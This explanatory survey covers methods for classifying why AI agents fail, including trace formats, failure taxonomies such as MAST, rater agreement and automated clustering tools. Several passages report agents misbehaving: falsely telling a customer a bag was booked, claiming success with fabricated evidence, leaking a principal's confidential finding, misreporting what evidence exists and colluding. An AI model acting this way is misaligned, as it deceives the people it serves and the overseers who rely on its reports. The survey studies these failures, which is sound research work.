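# Classifying why AI agents fail from large collections of execution traces

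## What an execution trace records and what a failure label claims

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. At each step, the model reads its task and everything that has happened so far, then either gives a final answer or calls a tool, such as a web search, a shell command or a database query. Software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop stops when the model gives a final answer or when it reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. People use agents to fix software bugs, serve customers and research questions on the web.

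Agents often fail, and a failed run leaves a record. Failure classification means collecting these records in bulk, sorting the failures into named types and counting them. Each defined type is called a failure mode, and a set of modes with rules for assigning them is a taxonomy. Developers use the counts to decide what to fix. But a label such as "misread a tool result" can mean different things depending on which part of the run the person assigning it had in mind.

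### The harness, the trace and the check

The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the prompts, the tools, any memory and the stopping rules. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together, so a failure can come from either.

A trace is the full, ordered record of one run, often called a trajectory, transcript or log. In Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, a standard file format for traces, for example, every step has a number, a source (the user, the system or the agent) and a message. An agent's step can also hold the model's reasoning, its tool calls with their arguments and results, and the number of tokens used (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Some models do not expose their reasoning, so *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026),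 a study of failed web-research runs, left them out.

Here is a short invented trace. The task is to book the cheapest direct flight from Lisbon to Oslo on 14 May that includes a checked bag.

| Step | What the agent does | What the tool returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for flights on 15 May | Four flights on 15 May |
| 2 | Spots the wrong date and searches for 14 May | A: direct, €180, cabin bag only. B: direct, €210, one checked bag. C: one stop, €150 |
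| 3 | Notes that A is cheapest and "includes a bag"; reserves A | Seat held. Checked bags: 0 |
| 4 | Pays | Error: payment service timed out |
| 5 | Pays again | Confirmed. Non-refundable |
| 6 | Tells the customer that the flight is booked, with one checked bag | Run ends |

A pass/fail check then decides whether the run succeeded. In this case, a script looks in the airline's database for a reservation on flight B but finds one on flight A, so the run fails. The agent's last message does not affect the result. For coding tasks, the check is usually a set of tests that the finished program has to pass.

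The check returns only pass or fail. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that this leaves out the actions and reasoning behind the result. A coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code.

A failed result can also lead people to blame an agent when the fault lies elsewhere. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents serve simulated airline customers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of 58 failed runs of a system in which one agent coordinates several others. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinator, and in 25 of those the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.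 Earlier annotators had blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of these 25 runs.

### Thousands of very long records

Real traces are far longer than six steps. Transluce, which makes a trace-reading tool called Docent, says a single trace can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. The 3,973 coding traces in *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) average about three million characters each, and those from one harness running Claude Sonnet 4 average more than ten million. Most of a trace tends to be tool output. The 1,243 failed traces that Liang and colleagues gathered averaged 65,100 tokens, of which 49,100 were tool output, so a reader has to search through pages of web text to find the one bad decision.

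The number of runs also grows quickly, because researchers try many models in many harnesses on the same tasks. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined seven models with three harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and produced 3,843 completed runs. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per trace, or 62.5 hours for 170 traces. At that pace, one person would need about eight months of full-time work to read all 3,843 runs.

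Researchers therefore hand much of the reading to a judge, a language model prompted to read a trace and assign a label or identify a step. But Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, calls it prohibitive for companies to have a language model read every trace their agents produce.

### Which error gets the label

Zhao and colleagues use "error" for a problem at one step and "failure" for the outcome of the whole run. The distinction matters because 71% of the successful runs in their sample contained at least one error. Finding an error in a failed trace therefore explains very little until someone specifies which error counts, and there are at least three candidates.

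| Rule | Step | Label on the Lisbon trace | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First error | 1 | Wrong search argument | Check dates before searching |
| First error never recovered from | 3 | Misread tool result | Check the bag allowance before reserving |
| Last visible error | 6 | False report of success | Compare the confirmation with the request before replying |

The first repair would have changed nothing, since the agent corrected the date itself. The third would have given the customer an honest message but left them with a non-refundable ticket they couldn't use. Only the second would have saved the booking, which is roughly why many recent studies prefer that rule. Barke and colleagues have annotators first mark every error in a trace and then pick the "critical" one, the earliest from which the agent does not recover. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) adds that a later step should not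 get the label if it only repeats or amplifies an earlier mistake, which rules out the payment at step 4.

A judge's measured accuracy also depends on the rule. Barke and colleagues compare the predicted category with the critical error, any error, the earliest error and the last error. A judge that answered "wrong search argument" for the Lisbon trace would be right under two of these four comparisons.

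People who agree on the rule can still apply it differently. Who&When is a public collection of 184 failed runs in which human annotators named the decisive step. Barke and colleagues describe one of these runs, where the agents recovered from the named step by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one and failed only later, because of an invented file path.

Zhao and colleagues put three markers on each failed run instead of one: the decisive error, the lock-in (the point after which they saw no recovery), and the first observable sign of trouble. In one of their traces, an agent tries to move into a code repository at step 2. The command silently fails, and the agent takes the empty output for success. By step 6 it has committed to building a website in the wrong folder. The first visible sign of trouble comes at step 23, when the version-control program Git reports that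 the folder is not a repository. In the Lisbon trace, the decisive error and the warning ("Checked bags: 0") both come at step 3, and lock-in comes at step 5, when the payment goes through. The Lisbon agent therefore had time to act on its warning, while the agent in the wrong folder got its warning only after lock-in. A single step label would hide this difference.

### One label or several, for a step or for the run

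Some studies label whole traces instead of individual steps. The judge in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares each trace with twelve definitions and assigns up to three labels, or none. It might label the Lisbon trace with both "misread tool result" and "false report of success", but the results table would not show that one led to the other.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) instead has annotators mark every step that contributed to the failure. If an agent repeats a query and keeps getting the same useless result, they mark each attempt after the first. If the Lisbon agent had tried a dead payment service five times, they would mark four of those attempts, and payment would look like its main weakness.

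Counting every error can give a much larger total than counting only the critical ones. In 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents, Barke and colleagues marked 295 errors but only 44 critical ones, one per run. A failure mode that was the most common overall would be missing from the critical errors if it never decided the outcome of a run. Liang and colleagues also allow one root cause per trace, but they let annotators mark a short span of acceptable steps instead of a single exact one.

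### Symptom and cause

A failure's symptom is the point where it becomes visible, and its cause is the earlier event that made it likely or certain. In the Lisbon trace, the reservation without a bag is a symptom of the misreading at step 3. *AgentAtlas* (2026) handles this distinction by giving each failure two labels, one for the kind of mistake and one for its impact, so the booking would count as a misread observation with a wrong final state.

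Most labels do not come in pairs, and a symptom label alone is a weak guide to the cause. Wang and colleagues labeled 95 failed runs with symptoms from MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, then traced each failure back to where it started. "Incorrect verification" applied to 44 runs. Those failures started with 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabricated facts, 6 garbled handoffs between agents, 4 misread results and 2 defective task descriptions. A developer who responded to the label by adding another checker would not know what it should check. The exact split is somewhat uncertain because a language model did the annotation and nobody has yet checked its labels against human ones.

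Calling something a cause is also a stronger claim than calling it a symptom, because it implies what would have happened otherwise. *CORRECT* (2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose replacement by a correct one would turn failure into success. In the Lisbon trace, the run would still fail if step 1 were replaced, but the agent would presumably book flight B if step 3 were. A person or judge who only reads the trace is guessing how the rest of the run would have gone. Researchers can sometimes test the guess by restarting the agent from points in its trace, as in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026).

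*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed run can have several valid attributions because there was more than one good way to do the task. One reader of the Lisbon trace blames the misreading, while another says that anyone can misread a line and that the real fault was paying after the tool had reported zero bags.

The cause of a failure may also lie outside the agent. When Transluce installed some software packages that were missing from InterCode, a coding benchmark, the share of tasks that GPT-4o solved rose from 68.6% to 78%. Labels for those failed runs that named only GPT-4o's mistakes would have missed this cause.

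### Measuring whether two raters agree

With so many choices open, the least one can ask of a set of labels is that two raters, working separately, arrive at the same ones. The raters may be two people, or a judge and a gold set, meaning traces that people have already labelled. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

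Suppose two raters go through 100 traces looking for one failure mode. Both mark it in 6 traces, each marks it alone in 4 more, and neither marks it in the other 86. They agree on 92 traces, so p_o is 0.92. Each marks 10 traces in total. If they had placed those marks at random, both would mark a given trace with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would leave it unmarked with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56.

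So 92% agreement is much less impressive than it sounds, because 86 of the 92 agreements are on traces that neither rater marked. A rater who marked nothing would still agree with either of them on 90 of the 100 traces, with a kappa of 0. Raw agreement overstates reliability in this way whenever a mode is rare, and most modes are rare in a taxonomy with a dozen or more.

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases, if one category is much more common than the others. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two examiners grading dogs' eyes for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because almost every eye was fit for breeding. When the researchers rearranged the data so that the two grades were about equally common, with the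 same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. Two studies of agent failures can therefore report very different kappas just because a failure mode was rarer in one of them. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* also reports some statisticians' criticism that kappa underestimates agreement on rare categories because it treats raters as if they guessed.

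It helps to report agreement on the marked cases alongside kappa. If a is the number of traces both raters marked, and b and c are the numbers marked by only the first and only the second rater, this agreement is 2a / (2a + b + c). In the example above, it is 12 / 20, or 60%.

Neither number shows that the labels are correct. Two raters who follow the last-visible-error rule would agree on step 6 of the Lisbon trace, and neither would mention the misread bag allowance.

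### Rates, shares and forecasts

There are two ways to count labeled failures. A failure mode's rate is its frequency among all runs, and its share is its fraction of the failures. Suppose an older model fails 40 runs in 100, ten of them by misreading tool results, so misreading has a rate of 10% and a share of 25%. A newer model fails 10 runs in 100, five of them by misreading, which gives a rate of 5% and a share of 50%. The newer model fails this way half as often, but a chart of shares would make misreading look like a growing problem.

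Anyone asking whether today's mix of failure types can forecast what stronger models will still get wrong has to deal with this, and with every choice of label described above.

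## Taxonomies built by people reading traces

Counting failure types requires a list of types. Most lists in use began with a few people who read failed runs, took notes and sorted the notes. They took this procedure from sociology, where it is called grounded theory.

### From notes to categories

Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out grounded theory in 1967 as a way to derive categories from the material instead of choosing them in advance. It begins with open coding, in which a reader gives each incident in a trace a short description that stays close to what happened. For the Lisbon trace, one note might read "took a fare with a cabin bag for one with a checked bag". In the next trace, an agent might take "0 rows updated" as a sign that its database command worked. The reader then decides whether the two incidents belong together, perhaps as "misread tool result", or whether the new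 one needs its own category. Grounded theorists call this constant comparison. Readers keep merging, splitting and redefining categories until they finish reading, then group the categories into families.

Researchers stop reading at saturation, when new traces no longer add new categories. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) define saturation so that a program can check it. Traces are read in batches until two batches in a row each add fewer new categories than a set threshold. They criticize researchers who build failure taxonomies by hand for using small samples and giving outsiders no way to check whether they stopped at the right time.

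Small samples can easily miss rare failures. If a failure mode occurs in 2% of failed runs, a random sample of 32 failed runs has a 52% chance of containing no case of it. The chance falls to 13% with 100 runs and 5% with 150. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) derives its whole taxonomy from 32 failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for developers, repeats the advice to start with at least 100 traces but says that number was not based on measurement. It also acknowledges that its author's early taxonomy left out the most common failures in the project's own traces, even though public taxonomies already covered related ones.

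Saturation also shows only that a list of categories covers the traces it came from. Readers can stop finding new categories in coding agents' traces and still have no category for failures in a price negotiation. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* acknowledges that its categories do not transfer directly to other kinds of agent. One partial check is to apply the definitions unchanged to a new domain, as Barke and colleagues did.

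### MAST

The best-known list is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Mert Cemri and colleagues at Berkeley published in 2025. They wanted to know why teams of language-model agents often did little better than a single agent. Six experts read 150 traces from popular multi-agent frameworks, where several agents with different roles message each other, and drafted a list using open coding and constant comparison.

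They then tested whether people could apply it. In each of three rounds, three annotators labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, which is high.

That figure covers at most 15 traces, and the annotators had spent the earlier rounds agreeing on what the definitions meant. It shows that three people who have discussed the definitions can apply them consistently, but a newcomer with only the written definitions might do worse. Fifteen traces are also too few to test the rare modes. Information withholding makes up less than 1% of MAST's labels, so the annotators may not have seen a clear case of it in these rounds.

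The final list has 14 modes in three groups. To apply it at scale, the researchers used OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as a judge. They gave it each trace with the definitions and worked examples, and it marked which modes were present. The kappa between its labels and human labels was 0.77. The table gives each mode's share of the labels across all 1,642 traces that o1 annotated.

| Group | Mode | Meaning | Share |
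|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobey task specification | Ignores a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Disobey role specification | Acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | Redoes finished steps for no reason | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | Drops recent context and falls back to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | Does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
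| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Conversation reset | Restarts a dialogue and loses its progress | 2.2% |
| | Fail to ask for clarification | Proceeds although something is unclear | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | Keeps back something another agent needs | 0.85% |
| | Ignored other agent's input | Disregards what another agent has told it | 1.9% |
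| | Reasoning–action mismatch | Does something other than what it reasoned | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | Stops before the task is complete | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Skips all or part of the checking | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | Checks, but passes a wrong result | 9.1% |

The group names can be misleading. Nearly two thirds of the labels in "inter-agent misalignment" come from two modes, drifting off the task and acting against one's own reasoning, that can also occur when an agent works alone. Without them, the group falls from 32.3% of all labels to about 12%, so the group total overstates how many failures come from using several agents.

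The percentages are also less stable than one decimal place suggests. Another breakdown in the MAST paper, based on 210 traces, gives 41.8% for system design, 36.9% for misalignment and 21.3% for verification. The misalignment share differs by almost five points between the two breakdowns. Chance alone could move a share by about three points in a sample of 210, and a different mix of frameworks and tasks could move it further. The groups rank in the same order both times, but the figures support little beyond that ranking. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) still quotes the older breakdown. Both breakdowns are now dated, since the systems ran on models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation.

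### Would better models be enough?

Cemri and colleagues conjectured that better models alone would not remove these failures. They drew a comparison with human organisations, which can fail badly even when every member is competent. To support the idea, they redesigned ChatDev, a framework in which agents play the staff of a software company, while keeping the same underlying model. Task success rose by 9.4 percentage points when they rewrote the role instructions so that agents kept to the company's hierarchy, and by 15.6 when they changed how agents had to review their work before a run could end.

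This is good evidence that the harness caused some of the failures, but much weaker evidence for the conjecture that better models are not sufficient to remove them. The redesigns show that some of these failures can be removed without a better model. A stronger model might also have removed them, by respecting the hierarchy without the new instructions or by writing programs that needed less review. Testing this would require running the original ChatDev with a stronger model.

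### One failed login, several labels

One of MAST's example traces shows how much the choice of taxonomy matters. A supervising agent tells a phone agent to log in to an app with an email address as the username, but the app requires a phone number. The phone agent has read the documentation and could tell the supervisor this, but doesn't. The logins fail, and after some back and forth the supervisor gives up.

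MAST classifies the phone agent's failure as information withholding. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) run 15 models in one shared harness on seven benchmarks and sort the failures into six categories, some for bad decisions and some for bad execution. They drew the categories from older benchmarks and from patterns in their own traces. Under their scheme, the phone agent's failure would instead be an invalid tool call, because the app rejected the username it received.

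Both labels are accurate. The invalid call is the symptom, and the withheld information is a cause, since the login would presumably have worked if the phone agent had shared what it knew. A developer who sees only the symptom might add a username format check, which would fix the problem in this app but leave the agents just as likely to withhold information in the next one.

The cause label takes more judgement, though. A reader can see in the log that the app refused the call, but to mark information as withheld, they have to establish that one agent knew something another needed and didn't pass it on. The same trace also supports other causes. The supervisor didn't ask what the app required, which would count in MAST as a failure to ask for clarification. The phone agent could have used the phone number but didn't, so a reader could also mark a mismatch between reasoning and action.

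*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explicitly sorts failures by symptom. Its ten modes are grouped by whether the failure appears in the trace's reasoning, control flow (looping, or stopping at the wrong time) or actions. The login would probably count as an "invocation issue", which means a tool was called incorrectly. An agent acting against its own reasoning is classified as an action failure, which doesn't imply that a second agent was involved.

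### Causes and aftermath in command-line runs

Zhao and colleagues built one list of reasons command-line runs went wrong and another of what agents did after lock-in, the point after which a run could no longer recover. They used both lists to label all 1,184 failed runs in their final dataset.

The list of causes has nine types in three groups. Epistemic errors, where the agent had access to the necessary information but ignored, forgot or misread it, account for 57.9% of decisive errors. The largest type is the false premise, an assumption the agent never checked (30.7%), followed by neglect of a stated requirement (14.9%). Competence errors, where the agent lacked the knowledge or skill, make up 32.8%, and obstacles in the environment account for most of the remaining 9.4%.

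What agents did after lock-in looks quite different:

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 9 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 21 |
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 2 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 17 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 8 |

Repetition, the most common mode in MAST, is not one of the nine causes and appears only in the aftermath. This gives a reason to doubt that a loop detector would rescue many runs, because an agent often starts looping when it already has no way forward. The two studies cover different systems, though, so this doesn't prove that MAST's repeated steps came too late to matter. Fabrication also tends to come late. It occurs in 26% of the failed runs, and in 84% of cases it begins at or after lock-in.

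The timing figures support the same conclusion. In half of the failed runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7, but the first visible sign typically came around step 16. A taxonomy built from visible signs will therefore give more weight to the later part of the run.

Finding the cause also requires knowing what the task demanded. Zhao and colleagues had a model read the opening part of a run and predict whether the run could no longer succeed. The model caught 3% of the failures that came from neglecting a requirement when it was given only the task's name, and 22% when it was given the core requirements. For failures caused by the environment, the requirements hardly helped (38% against 42%), because an agent that keeps hitting a missing program or a blocked connection is visibly in trouble.

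Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, then two people separately read each trace, checked the evidence and chose the cause labels. Their agreement, measured on far more traces than MAST's 15, ranged from a kappa of 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label. But the draft may have nudged both people towards the same answer, so the kappas could overstate how clearly the labels are defined.

The boundary between the epistemic and competence groups is also debatable. In one run, an agent has to create a shared directory and puts `sudo`, a program that grants administrator rights, in front of the command. It gets an error message that `sudo` was not found, concludes that it lacks permission, and eventually creates the directory in the wrong place. Zhao and colleagues call this a false premise, since the message meant only that the program was not installed. One could as easily call it a knowledge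 gap, because the agent did not know what the message meant. The distinction matters for forecasting because the paper's main finding is that agents fail more from misusing information than from lacking ability. That finding would weaken if enough cases like this one were reclassified. The epistemic group is still the largest in all 21 combinations of model and harness, with between 44% and 80% of the failures.

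### Teams whose members keep secrets

The agents in a MAST trace all work towards the same goal. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) also includes agents with competing goals. In its 488 scenarios, every agent has its own private documents, tools and credentials and acts for its own principal, the person or organisation it represents. Some teams share a goal, such as legal specialists who each hold part of a file, while others are made up of rivals, such as a buyer and a seller.

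The researchers derived A2-Failures from more than 2,500 runs. It lists 20 failure modes in four categories: finding and using other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and conduct towards the agent's principal. Software first tagged events such as messages between agents. The researchers then did open coding until saturation and checked the important tags against logs of what had happened on each agent's machine, because an agent's statements about its own situation are unreliable. In an antitrust case, for example, the lead agent's report listed an expert's report as "not provided", but another agent in its directory had the document and the lead had never asked for it.

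Shekkizhar and colleagues also compared each of their modes with the nearest one in MAST:

| Relation to MAST | Modes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same failure in both | 5 | Filing the result before a colleague has replied |
| Similar, but more acute | 6 | Treating another agent's report of evidence as the evidence |
| Changed in meaning | 2 | Disclosing what one's principal wants kept private |
| No equivalent | 7 | Two parties filing records that should match but don't |

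Two of the failure modes change meaning between settings. Withholding information was the failure in the phone-app trace, but it can be part of a negotiator's job. In one contract dispute, a supplier's agent and a customer's agent agreed on $24,000 in credits, and the settlement passed all ten checks on the outcome, even though the supplier's agent had revealed a confidential finding about who caused an outage. To label that message correctly, a reader has to know whom the agent works for and what it was told to protect.

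Conversely, the researchers say that three MAST modes do not arise when each agent keeps its own context: lost conversation history, conversation resets and step repetition. The claim about step repetition is doubtful, because their own category "delegation without integration" includes repetition by agents that keep asking a colleague for something after hearing that it is unavailable, and by teams that keep cycling through enquiries without ever submitting anything.

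A2-Failures lists failures that occur but does not give reliable rates for them. Language-model agents did much of the analysis, people checked what they could, and the researchers accept that they may have missed some failures. At least one of the modes would be useless for sorting runs. "No re-check" means that an agent never goes back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, and the researchers found no run in which an agent did. A label that fits every run can describe a weakness of current agents, but it cannot explain why one run failed and another succeeded.

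### Which categories recur

Albayaydh and colleagues tried to merge the existing lists. They collected 27 papers from 2023 to 2026, listed more than 60 named categories of error, and grouped them into six clusters: tool calls, planning under constraints, decline over long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and the validity of the measurements. They find it reassuring that separate research teams had arrived at similar categories.

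The paper merges categories rather loosely. It combines "hallucinated function names" from one benchmark with "incorrect function-call counts" from another, although an agent can make the wrong number of calls to functions that exist. It also matches MAST's three groups to its own clusters on coordination and measurement. But MAST's verification group covers agents that fail to check their own work, while the measurement cluster covers benchmarks with leaked solutions or weak tests, so the two have little in common beyond the idea of checking. The paper describes itself as a narrative synthesis and accepts that another team might have drawn the boundaries elsewhere.

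A comparison of individual modes is more informative. In the table below, a dash means that the list has no close match.

| Failure | MAST | Zhao and colleagues | Bi and colleagues | A2-Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores a stated requirement | Disobey task specification | Specification neglect | Instruction unfollowing | Scope distortion |
| Relies on something unchecked | No or incomplete verification | False premise, premature action | – | No re-check |
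| Stops too early | Premature termination | Only after lock-in | Premature termination | Filing with a request outstanding |
| Repeats itself | Step repetition | Only after lock-in | Step loop | Part of delegation without integration |
| Acts against its own reasoning | Reasoning–action mismatch | – | Action mismatch | Asserted capability |

All four lists include ignoring a stated requirement, and they cover both single agents and teams, in coding and in commerce. Relying on something without checking it is nearly as widespread. These two failures are the most likely to be shared by language-model agents in general.

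However, this agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because Bi and colleagues drew on MAST when they made their list, and Shekkizhar and colleagues knew it well enough to map every mode. Applying MAST to new traces isn't an independent test either, because it can only find MAST's modes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied it to agents that carry out investigations and again found step repetition the most common failure, with 86 instances for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. This shows that agents still repeated themselves with newer models and outside the original frameworks, but not whether a reader starting from scratch would have chosen to count repetition.

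Categories can also change meaning when another paper borrows them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) matches three failures of its forecasting agents to MAST, and two of the matches fit. In the third failure, the agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates. The paper places this closest to MAST's mode 2.4, which it describes as agents reaching different interpretations of the same target, but mode 2.4 in MAST is information withholding.

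Human taxonomies miss some failures because of how their categories are divided. Lu and colleagues compared program-generated categories with a human taxonomy that sorts errors by module, such as planning or action. The program identified agents that announce a change of plan but never carry it out. The human taxonomy had no category for this failure because it falls between planning and action. Its broad "inefficient plan" category also grouped problems that need quite different fixes.

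Other categories depend on the set-up. Agents can reset a conversation or disobey a role only if the set-up gives them conversations and roles. The buyers in Shekkizhar and colleagues' car market colluded only when their instructions encouraged it. Format errors can also depend on the harness. When Zhu and colleagues replaced a benchmark's text commands with structured tool calls, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on database tasks rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, largely, it seems, because the harness no longer failed to parse its answers. Someone comparing failure labels from before and after would have seen that category shrink and might have credited the model, which had not changed, with learning to format its commands.

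## Automated methods for sorting thousands of traces

A list of failure modes can go out of date whenever developers change the harness or give the agent a new kind of task. Language models can help rebuild the list by finding failure modes that nobody has written down yet, which is called discovery. Once the list is finished, they can also help with application, the separate job of assigning its modes to every trace.

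Counts from discovery are poor estimates of how often each failure mode occurs. If a model summarises the Lisbon trace as "told the customer that the ticket included a bag when it didn't", the trace will join a group about false reports, and the misread fare will go uncounted. In application, the judge checks every trace for the same modes, so the counts are comparable.

### Discovery by recursive clustering

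Docent, Transluce's trace-reading tool, handles discovery by summarising traces and then grouping the summaries. A worked example in Transluce's documentation has four steps:

1. A database query picks 100 traces.
2. A small model, GPT-5.4 mini, reads each trace in a separate call and describes the agent's mistakes in one or two sentences.
3. A second query collects the 100 summaries into one list.
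4. A larger model, GPT-5.5, reads the whole list and sorts it into five to ten categories.

The first round of clustering often produces groups that are too broad to act on. For a travel-booking agent, one group might be "mishandles booking details", which could cover wrong dates, missing bags and misspelt names. Transluce therefore suggests clustering again within each group until the failures are both actionable (specific enough that a developer could take a clear next step) and prevalent (common in the data). Each split makes the failures more specific but less common, and after enough splits every group would hold a single trace. For example, "overlooks the baggage allowance" is easier to fix than "mishandles booking details", but it covers fewer runs.

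The later rounds have to return to the original traces, because a summary such as "booked the wrong flight" omits the detail needed to distinguish a misread fare from a wrong date.

People then check samples from each group. Docent attaches citations to its claims, but each step can cite only its own input. The model that groups the summaries can cite a summary but not the trace line behind it, so a reviewer has to follow the summary's own citations to find that line. The reviewer should also check the script, since a coding agent usually writes it. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that coding agents can parse data wrongly, make unjustified assumptions or cherry-pick examples, and that none of this is apparent in the final output.

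### Mining a sample in batches

When one prompt can't hold all the summaries, a model can group them in batches and then merge the groups. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this for coding agents working with and without skills, which are short files of instructions for a type of task. Its sample of 240 run records, drawn from 8,135, was spread across benchmarks, experimental conditions, successes and failures.

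Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each sampled run and filled in a form: a short explanation, a free-text name for the main reason the run succeeded or failed, secondary factors, and at least one quotation as evidence. This gave 238 usable labels, which the researchers split into batches of about 60. For each batch, the model proposed 8 to 14 modes and assigned every run to exactly one. In a final prompt, the model saw only the names, definitions and counts of the batch modes and merged them into 12. Ordinary code then moved each run from its batch mode to the matching final mode, so the merge could not drop any runs.

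One person confirmed that all 238 labels fitted their traces, then independently sorted the labels into the 12 modes and agreed with the model on 95.8% of them (kappa 0.952). Both tests are fairly easy. A reader who sees the label first may accept it when another would have fitted better, and filing "missing Python dependency" under environment failures takes much less judgement than finding the failure in a trace.

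### How discovery goes wrong

Failures can end up grouped by wording instead of cause. "Did not verify the bag" and "did not verify the date" look alike, although one agent may have misread a tool result and the other may never have had the right date. An agent that mistakes a cabin-bag fare for one with a checked bag and an agent that mistakes "0 rows updated" for success have made the same kind of error, but their summaries share almost no words. The risk is greatest in a merge like the one above, where the model is given only names and definitions.

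The prompt can also influence which failure modes a model finds. Jiang and colleagues wanted the vocabulary to emerge from the data, but their batch prompt listed patterns to cover, including environment failures, output-format mismatches, timeouts and ignored skills. All four appear in the final 12 modes. They may well have been common, but the study can't show that the model would have found them without the list.

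Results can also change with the batch. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs is absent from more than half of all batches of 60. When it does appear, there will probably be only one case, and since every run must get a mode, the model is likely to put it in the most similar larger group. A different shuffle might put two or three cases in the same batch and lead the model to create a new mode. Jiang and colleagues fixed their random seed, which makes the sample repeatable but does not show whether another seed would produce the same list of modes. A simple test is to repeat discovery with new batches and count how often pairs of traces that shared a group are grouped together again.

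Catch-all groups such as "other" and "poor planning" are easy to spot, but some have specific-sounding names. One of the 12 modes, "skill guidance misapplied or ignored", covers 10% of the runs that had a skill. It combines agents that follow instructions too rigidly with agents that don't follow them at all, and the two need opposite fixes.

### Agentic CLEAR

*Agentic CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer, 2026) describes an open-source tool from IBM Research that evaluates each run in several ways before looking for patterns. A judge scores and comments on every step, then on the whole trace. It also lists requirements based on the task description and checks which ones the agent met. A second stage groups the comments into recurring issues for the whole system and for each component. In an agent that operates everyday apps, for example, hallucinations came mainly from the planning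 components rather than those that carried out the plan.

Across seven combinations of agent, model and benchmark, the tool produced 195 issues. The issues depended heavily on which model was the judge, so the choice could change a developer's priorities. On the same traces, GPT-OSS-120B wrote short, general issues, such as "misused tool arguments or invoked the wrong tool", while GPT-5 wrote issues that were twice as long and focused more on faulty reasoning and missing checks.

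Yehudai and colleagues tested whether the issues matched human findings by mapping them to the categories of TRAIL, a set of traces in which people had marked the errors. They compared the labels on 117 runs using F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels found. Micro F1 pools all labels, so common categories count more, while macro F1 gives every category equal weight.

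| Method | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the four commonest categories | 0.459 | 0.199 |
| Guess at random, by category frequency | 0.342 | 0.288 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 0.427 | 0.374 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.497 | 0.459 |

GPT-5 clearly does better on the rarer categories, but on micro F1 it barely beats a method that doesn't use the trace. These figures include partial matches between an issue and a category. With full matches only, GPT-5's macro F1 falls to 0.368 and GPT-OSS-120B's to 0.261, which is below random guessing. A stronger current model might do better than either.

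The judge's scores also predict success better on some tasks than on others. This is measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-5's whole-trace scores reached an AUC of 0.89 on the everyday apps but only 0.55 on airline customer service, where scores based on its requirement lists reached 0.60. Many of the airline tasks require the agent to refuse the customer's request, but the judge wrote its requirements from the request alone, so it rewarded agents for granting it. The faulty tasks that Kirgis and colleagues found in τ-Bench Airline may also have lowered these figures. Still, if a judge can hardly tell failed runs from successful ones, there is little reason to trust its explanations of the failures.

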